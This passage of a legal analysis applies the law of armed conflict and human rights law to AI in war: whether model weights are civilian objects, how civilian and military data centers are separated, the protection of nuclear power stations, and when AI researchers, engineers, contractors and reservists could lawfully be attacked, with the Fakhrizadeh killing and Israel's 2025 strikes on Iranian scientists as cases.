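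*Military Objectives 2.0* (Mačák 2015) defends the minority view. Mačák argues that Article 52 refers to destroying or neutralizing objects, and that data can be destroyed or altered like other things that armies attack. He also argues that the majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "object" without explaining it or considering the treaty's context and purpose. He does not think a new interpretation of an existing word needs supporting state practice the way a new customary rule does.

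Costa Rica also argues that the law protected medical and tax records when they were paper files. A supporter of the Tallinn majority could answer that the law protected only the paper, which is consistent but hard to justify, since people relied on the records for the information in them. The majority's better objection is that if all data counted as an object, altering a trivial file could count as an attack on civilian property. States could avoid that result by requiring a minimum level of harm, but they have not agreed on one.

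*Military objectives*, in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, lists Chile, Denmark and Israel among the states that do not regard data as an object. Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data, although Romania calls its view preliminary. France protects "content data" such as bank and medical records, while Brazil says the question needs further reflection. The Red Cross finds it difficult to reconcile the law's purpose with a reading that permits deleting or tampering with essential civilian data, and it wants states to agree that the law protects civilian data.

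### Wiping model weights

Suppose State A's hackers delete every copy of the weights of a model that only shops and advertisers use, but leave the servers working. Under the Tallinn majority view, this would probably not be an attack, so the ban on attacking civilian objects would not protect the weights. Under Mačák's view, the weights are a civilian object, and deleting them is unlawful no matter how much State A hopes to gain.

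Now suppose State B's army uses the model to choose targets and two million civilians use it too. On the majority view, State A could normally delete the weights without weighing the civilians' loss. On Mačák's view, the weights are a military objective, so State A may delete them, but only after a proportionality assessment. His view therefore gives civilians more protection while still allowing attacks on military data. The dispute over shared buildings would also arise here, and nobody can divide a single set of weights into military and civilian parts.

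The majority's position has exceptions. Even Israel and Denmark accept that deleting the weights can be an attack if State A expects the deletion to kill patients in hospitals that depend on the model. Israel also notes that the duty to respect and protect medical units applies whether or not data is an object. Some Tallinn experts might also consider the deletion an attack if a server existed only to run the model and could not do so until somebody reinstalled the weights.

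Weights also fit poorly into a distinction between code and content. Mačák notes that Heather Harrison Dinniss limits her analysis to data that makes a system operate and excludes records such as tax files. Weights are stored numbers, like records, but the model cannot run without them, so they resemble code more closely. A state that protects only bank and medical records might not protect weights, and one that protects only "essential" civilian data might not protect the weights of a model that only wrote advertisements.

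In April 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service reportedly destroyed 300 terabytes of data at OwenCloud, a Russian data center whose customers included telecommunications companies and the military. War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025) cites the operation as an example of states now targeting cloud infrastructure. In Mačák's view, the hackers should have distinguished military data from civilian data. In the majority view, they had to do so only if the operation would damage equipment, disable it in a way that required new parts, or physically harm people.

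Article 57(1) might narrow the gap between the two views, because it requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations, not only in attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* proposes this duty as the most promising way to protect data in war. The duty could require State A to delete only the army's version of a model if both versions are on the same server. But it sets no clear limit on the harm State A may cause, and a state that denies that data is an object could argue that the duty does not cover data.

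### The defender's duty to separate military and civilian computing

State B also has to protect its civilians. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives and to protect them against the effects of attacks. Rule 121 of the Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber attacks, for instance by separating or shielding civilian systems.

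The March analysis suggests that an army avoid data centers with civilian customers, use physically separate facilities or modules, or at least keep its software away from health and banking data. Amazon makes portable data centers for the Pentagon that can run separately from the company's civilian sites. South Korea has put more than a thousand military computer systems in a dedicated center run by its defense ministry. North Korean hackers still stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files in 2016, so the separation protected civilian services but not military secrets.

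Separating military systems from civilian ones is not always feasible. Israel argues that commercial cloud companies provide computing power that its own data centers cannot match. State B's army could make a similar argument if the only cluster large enough to run its model belonged to a commercial developer. Separate military facilities may also be easier for State A to find and attack. But the United States said in 2012 that a state may not use civilian infrastructure to try to shield military objectives from attack. Buzatu also warns that putting military systems in shared clouds makes civilian infrastructure more likely to become a target.

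*Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) says that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in war. This is especially true of AI clusters, since State B could not build a second one in the first week of fighting. But it could plan separate power supplies and server halls before construction, and require hospitals to keep backups elsewhere.

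If State B fails to do this, State A must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians. State A could not ignore a foreseeable hospital failure just because State B's army should have used another building.

### Nuclear power stations that supply data centers

State A might prefer to stop the data center by attacking its electricity supply. If the supply comes from a gas-fired station that is a military objective, the ordinary rules apply, and State A must count any foreseeable deaths in homes and hospitals that lose power. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I also gives nuclear stations special protection against attacks that could release radiation.

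The protection ends only if the station provides electricity "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. A station that powers the training of a commercial model does not meet this test. If the data center runs targeting software, State A could argue that the electricity directly supports military operations, but an attack on the station would probably still fail the second condition, because State A could instead attack the data center or cut the power line near it. Attacking the station's electrical connections would be much more dangerous, because a nuclear plant may rely on outside power to cool its reactor.

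Malware could also cause a release of radiation. France says that cyber operations must take account of the special protection of installations containing dangerous forces, and that this protection covers the computer systems and data needed to operate them. Using malware instead of a missile would not exempt State A from Article 56.

The article also protects other military objectives at or near a nuclear station if an attack on them could cause such a release, with a similar exception. This could cover a data center built beside the nuclear station that powers it. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, although the United States is not bound by Article 56. States that are bound must try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear stations, so State B should not move its army's targeting software to such a campus to deter an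 attack.

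## Whether AI researchers may be targeted

The last of the seven acts State A is considering is to kill a leading AI researcher at her home in State B. In peacetime this would violate her right to life and State B's rights, whatever she is building. The killing could be lawful only in an armed conflict, and only if she belonged to State B's armed forces or was taking a direct part in the fighting.

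### Killing a researcher in peacetime

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. A researcher asleep at home does not pose the kind of imminent danger that would justify lethal force, even if State A sincerely fears the model she is training.

States disagree about whether the covenant applies abroad, as they do about privacy. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that the covenant protects people in other countries whose lives a state's actions affect directly and foreseeably. The United States rejects that reading. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violating the right to life of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer whom two men had poisoned in London. In 2001 the same court had refused to hear a case about people killed when NATO bombed a television station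 in Belgrade, because it did not consider them within the attacking states' jurisdiction. European human rights law may therefore apply more clearly to a poisoning than to a missile strike.

State B's own claim does not depend on that dispute. An agent who shoots the researcher exercises State A's power on State B's territory, which violates State B's sovereignty. The killing is probably also a use of force, which is what Britain called the Salisbury poisoning.

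### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, often called the father of Iran's nuclear weapons program, was killed on a road outside Tehran in November 2020. Michael Schmitt writes in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that Israel killed him with a robotic machine gun. Israel did not publicly claim the attack at the time. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, responded that a targeted killing abroad, outside an armed conflict, violates human rights law and the UN Charter.

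Whether Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict is therefore central. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation “Rising Lion”* (2026) maintains that a conflict with Iran began years before June 2025. If it had begun by November 2020, the legality of attacking Fakhrizadeh depended on his status. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) describes him as a member of the armed forces or a similar formation, which would have made him a lawful target even on a weekend drive. If there was no conflict, his rank made no difference, because a state may not kill foreign officers or professors in peacetime.

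The best evidence that an armed conflict existed in 2020 is that Israel was bombing Iranian forces in Syria, including earlier that month. That would probably meet the Red Cross's low threshold. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American law professor, holds that an armed conflict requires an exchange of organized fighting. According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, she thinks that none existed even when Israel attacked on June 13, 2025. Lawyers usually defend a low threshold because the protections of the law of armed conflict then apply sooner, but soldiers and officers can also be lawfully killed sooner.

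In the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, doubts that any conflict started by Israel and Iran's exchange of strikes in October 2024 was still under way in June 2025, after more than six months without fighting. He also finds no conclusive evidence that Iran had enough control over Hamas, Hezbollah or the Houthis to make their wars with Israel a conflict between Israel and Iran.

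Killing a researcher might also start an armed conflict. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, lawyers debated whether the law of armed conflict applies to the attack that starts a war. Zwanenburg thinks it does. Even if it does, State A's missile would still violate the UN Charter, and the Human Rights Committee considers that a state violates the right to life whenever its act of aggression kills someone. If the law of armed conflict applies and the researcher is a civilian, deliberately killing her would also be a war crime.

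### When civilians lose their protection

In war, State A may attack members of State B's armed forces but not civilians. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consulted experts for five years, and when they could not agree on several points, it published its own interpretation in 2009. The ICRC's guidance sets three criteria, and an act must meet all of them:

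- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack. Military harm does not have to be severe or physical, so interfering with an army's computer network can be enough.
- Direct causation: the act is likely to cause that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
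- Belligerent nexus: the act is designed to help one side in the conflict by harming the other. This depends on the purpose of the operation and not on the person's motives. An engineer working under threat can qualify, but not one who is totally unaware of her part in the fighting.

Causation will decide most cases involving AI. In the ICRC's view, someone who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop does not directly cause the later explosion, but the person who plants it does. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun firing at the front takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives it from a factory to a port does not. Distance doesn't matter in itself, since someone steering a drone from another continent can still directly cause harm. Work that an army could not fight without, such as growing its food, does not count as direct participation for that reason alone.

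The one-step test is controversial. Schmitt, who took part in the meetings, recalls that the experts with military experience firmly rejected the ICRC's treatment of bomb makers. Such bombs were killing more coalition soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon, and their makers often worked close to where others would soon use them. The ICRC answered a similar objection by arguing that a looser test would turn much of the population into targets, since nearly everyone contributes something to a modern war.

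### Weapons scientists

The ICRC lists scientific research and weapons design as indirect participation in hostilities, unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation. According to a footnote, some experts doubted whether this should apply in extreme cases, where one civilian's expertise was of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value" for the outcome of a war. They gave the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

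The footnote reports a disagreement and does not create an exception. Zwanenburg cites the record of the 2006 meeting, where several experts insisted that there had been a consensus since the Second World War that nuclear weapons experts were not direct participants in hostilities, however valuable their work. One expert suggested that those who built the bomb during the war might be different. Schmitt remembers this suggestion finding "a fair degree of traction", so even those who attended recall the balance of opinion differently.

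The United States takes a broader view. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) uses the phrase "direct part in hostilities" but states that the United States has not adopted the rule in Article 51. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article about the manual, calls the American approach more expansive than the ICRC's. American lawyers also consider how much an activity contributes to the enemy's ability to fight, a much looser link than a single causal step. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the United States regards civilian scientists in key positions in a weapons program as "quasi-combatants" whom an enemy might lawfully attack, a view that most academic experts reject.

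Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, strongly influenced the American view. He distinguished civilians who support the war effort in general from those who work directly on the military effort, such as the scientists who developed radar and rockets. In a 1989 memorandum he proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a civilian may be a lawful target if the government exempts him from military service because his civilian job is worth more to the war.

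Parks's rule does not reliably identify who is fighting. Governments at war have exempted coal miners and farmers from conscription, and hardly anyone would call those workers combatants. If State B exempted every AI engineer from the draft to protect its economy, an engineer could be exempt without ever having worked on a weapon.

### The Iranian scientists killed in June 2025

Israel killed nuclear scientists during its attack on Iran in June 2025. On June 14 its armed forces announced the deaths of nine senior scientists and experts, and a day later news reports put the number at 14 or more, according to Zwanenburg. Whether killing them was legal is a separate question from whether Israel had a right to attack Iran.

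The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs divides the scientists into two groups. Some were military scientists, whom Israel treated as members of Iran's armed forces. The others worked for SPND, a defense ministry research organization that Fakhrizadeh had led. Israel says that they were taking a direct part in hostilities because they were using "exceptional, necessary expertise" to develop and assemble nuclear weapons for use against Israel. It expected their work to have a pivotal effect on the outcome of the conflict. This wording closely follows the ICRC's footnote.

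Schmitt leans toward accepting the argument for scientists who knowingly worked on a bomb. He thinks the threshold of harm is easy to meet, because mere possession of a nuclear weapon would force Israel to plan its operations more cautiously. In his view, a scientist who knowingly joins a weapons program also meets the nexus requirement. On causation, he rejects the one-step test and asks whether the person's work is indispensable to the ability to use force against the enemy. He would treat unclear cases as direct participation, because that would give civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. But he stresses that he had only public information, which was not enough for a firm conclusion.

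Zwanenburg reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that the scientists appeared to be civilians, that designing weapons is part of the general war effort, and that no scientist today contributes as much as Robert Oppenheimer did 80 years ago. Völkerrechtsblog calls any deliberate killing of the civilian scientists a war crime. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has accused Israel of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions over the June operation as a whole.

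The case against Israel is stronger for the civilian scientists. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence agencies had assessed in March 2025 that it was not building one. Even if Israel had better information, others still had to finish the bomb, mount it on a missile and decide to threaten or use it before a scientist's work could harm Israeli forces. Under Schmitt's test, those steps might not matter if the scientist's work was indispensable to the process as a whole. But a laboratory can be just as indispensable, which is a reason to attack the laboratory if it is a military objective, not evidence that the scientist was already fighting. Israel would not need to show that scientists were fighting if they were soldiers, though Zwanenburg knew of no claim that they were when he wrote in June.

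Israel struck some of the scientists at home, also killing relatives and neighbors. Iranian media reported that Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber died at a relative's house on June 24, days after a strike on his home in Tehran killed his 17-year-old son. Under every legal view, a scientist's family are civilians. If the scientist was also a civilian, the attack was unlawful regardless of who else was in the house. If he was a lawful target, the attacker had to include harm to his family in its proportionality assessment and consider whether it could feasibly attack him elsewhere. Fakhrizadeh's wife was in the car when he died and reportedly was not hit, which suggests that this is sometimes feasible.

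### Why AI researchers are a weaker case

Even if Israel was right about the Iranian scientists, most AI researchers would not be lawful targets. A nuclear warhead has only military uses, so a person who knowingly helps to assemble one almost certainly knows its purpose. A general-purpose model may be used to write advertisements or to plan air raids, and its developers may not know which. Schmitt himself thinks that research meets the nexus requirement only if the researcher is doing it in order to produce or use a weapon, not just because it turns out to be useful for one.

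It is also harder to argue that an AI researcher has exceptional expertise. Large teams train advanced models, and much of what they know is in code and documents that their colleagues can read. Once training is finished, the weights work without the people who made them, so killing a researcher would not deprive an army of a model it already has. State A might have a stronger case that someone is indispensable if only three people knew how to make a secret military model work and the army needed it within days.

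A supporter of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction could reply that superintelligence would change the balance of power more than a nuclear bomb, so the person who builds it matters more than any wartime physicist. This applies Schmitt's argument about possession to AI. It might satisfy the threshold of harm if State B were about to obtain a system that its army would certainly use. But it would not meet the ICRC's test for causation, and it rests on a forecast about technology that nobody has built. The countries that most fear each other's AI projects are also at peace, so the argument fails regardless of the three criteria.

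### Five people in State B

Suppose State A and State B are at war, and State A knows where each of the following people lives and works.

Suppose a researcher at a private company improves general-purpose AI models, and State B's army is one of the company's many customers. She is a civilian, and her work neither harms State A in one causal step nor is meant to, so the ICRC's approach would protect her from direct attack. Schmitt's approach would also protect her, as long as her research is general. If she moved to a military weapons program, the ICRC's approach would still protect her, but lawyers who follow Parks might consider her a lawful target.

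An engineer at the same company adjusts the army's targeting model during a battle. State A has begun hiding its guns under a new kind of netting, so each evening he retrains the model on that day's drone images so that it can find the guns before the next morning's bombardment. He is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, even though he works 500 kilometers from the front. The ICRC counts identifying targets and analyzing tactical intelligence for attacking forces as parts of an operation, and it includes everyone on a drone team, from computer specialists to radio operators. A colleague who prepares the model's yearly update, with no particular operation in mind, is closer to a weapons designer.

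Lawyers disagree about how long the engineer remains a target. In the ICRC's view, a civilian who takes part in hostilities by computer loses protection only during the act and the preparations that form part of it, so he would regain it when he logged off. The United States rejects this "revolving door", denying that a civilian who fights repeatedly regains protection between attacks, and Schmitt agrees. But the ICRC regards a contractor whom the army gives a continuous combat function as effectively a member of the armed forces, which narrows the disagreement. If the engineer's permanent job is to tune the model for each bombardment, State A could probably attack him at home under either view.

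A contractor keeps the army's servers running by replacing failed drives and checking the cooling. The ICRC treats most contractors as civilians, even if they travel with the troops and do work that soldiers used to do. Maintaining the servers preserves the army's capacity to fight, which is indirect participation, like supplying it with electricity. But if State A's hackers attack the servers and he fights them off, that is direct participation, because he is defending a military objective against the enemy. Stopping an ordinary criminal from stealing customer data is not direct participation, but a contractor watching an intrusion on a screen may be unable to tell whether the intruder is a criminal or the enemy.

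An engineer's location also affects his risk of being targeted. UNIDIR expects that armies may soon need technology companies' civilian engineers at or near the front to keep their systems working. An engineer who repairs a targeting computer there so that a battery can resume firing resembles a driver who delivers shells to an active gun, but one who repairs it in a depot for later use does not.

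The fourth person is a company executive who is also a reserve officer. On June 13, 2025, the US Army commissioned four senior technology figures, including executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the army part-time. Suppose the executive serves in a similar unit in State B. While she is on duty, State A may attack her as a member of the armed forces, even if she only gives advice about software. In the ICRC's view, reservists regain civilian protection when they leave active duty and return to civilian life. When she is back at her civilian job, State A therefore may not attack her merely because she is a reservist.

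State A might object that she never really returns to civilian life, since the army can call her up at any time. The Defense Department similarly justifies treating all soldiers as targets on the ground that their commanders can assign them to combat at any time. But a state with conscription can call up almost anyone, and that does not make its whole adult population targetable. The harder problem is that State A would rarely know when she was on duty. If she spent an hour of reserve duty at her company desk, State A could lawfully attack her during that hour but not during the next. Commissioning executives therefore puts them, and the colleagues who sit near them, at some additional risk.

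The fifth person is a uniformed officer who works in the army's AI laboratory. State A may attack him at any time, whether he is training a targeting model or a program that schedules dental appointments. The Department of Defense says that soldiers may be attacked even while they are queuing for food, playing sports or sleeping. The exceptions are medical personnel, chaplains, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The law also limits how State A may attack him. For example, an agent who poses as a civilian courier to get close enough to kill him commits perfidy, which is forbidden. A civilian who does the same research at the next desk remains protected from direct attack. Although this distinction may seem arbitrary, an attacker can recognise a uniform much more easily than the content of someone's research.

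### Staff inside a targeted data center

If the data center is a military objective, State A may destroy it even if the attack kills civilian technicians inside, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions. But working there does not make the technicians themselves lawful targets. State A may not follow one of them home and shoot him, or bomb the bus that takes the night shift to the site.

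There is disagreement over whether an attacker must count civilian AI researchers inside a military objective when assessing proportionality. The ICRC's experts widely agreed that civilians known to be inside a military objective do count, unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. In their example, an attacker may destroy an ammunition truck far from the front but must take the civilian driver's probable death into account.

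The first edition of the American manual, published in 2015, suggested that people who worked in military objectives had accepted the risk, so their deaths need not rule out an attack. Critics objected, and the Pentagon revised the text in December 2016. Savage, in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat*, reported that the new rules covered human shields and workers at weapons factories. Under the revision, the rules on proportionality and precautions generally protect civilians who work in military facilities, according to Defence Online (2016).

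Israel's position is less clear. Völkerrechtsblog reports that Israel's armed forces treat the Iranian nuclear sites as purely military, which could mean that they don't count harm to anyone inside as harm to civilians. Critics reply that a building's status doesn't change the status of the people in it. They are right, because the law classifies objects by what they contribute to military action and people by membership or conduct. Ignoring harm to the staff would also go further than the view on shared buildings that lawyers attribute to Israel and the United States, under which an attacker may ignore harm to civilian servers but must still count harm to civilians.

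Counting technicians' deaths as civilian harm can affect when a commander may strike, or whether the strike can go ahead at all. Suppose 60 technicians work at State B's data center during the day and four at night, and a strike would stop the army's targeting software for two days. A commander who counts them must strike at night if that would achieve the same military result, and might have to cancel a daytime strike if the expected military gain was small, while one who ignores them has no legal reason to prefer the night. State A could also find out whether the army's own soldiers operate the servers, since soldiers' deaths would not count.

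State A's purpose also matters. If it attacks at noon because it wants to kill the engineers, whom State B could not easily replace, it makes civilians the object of its attack, even though it could lawfully have destroyed the building at midnight. It also may not count the loss of their skills as part of the military advantage, because the law lets an attacker accept civilian deaths as a side effect but not seek them as a gain.
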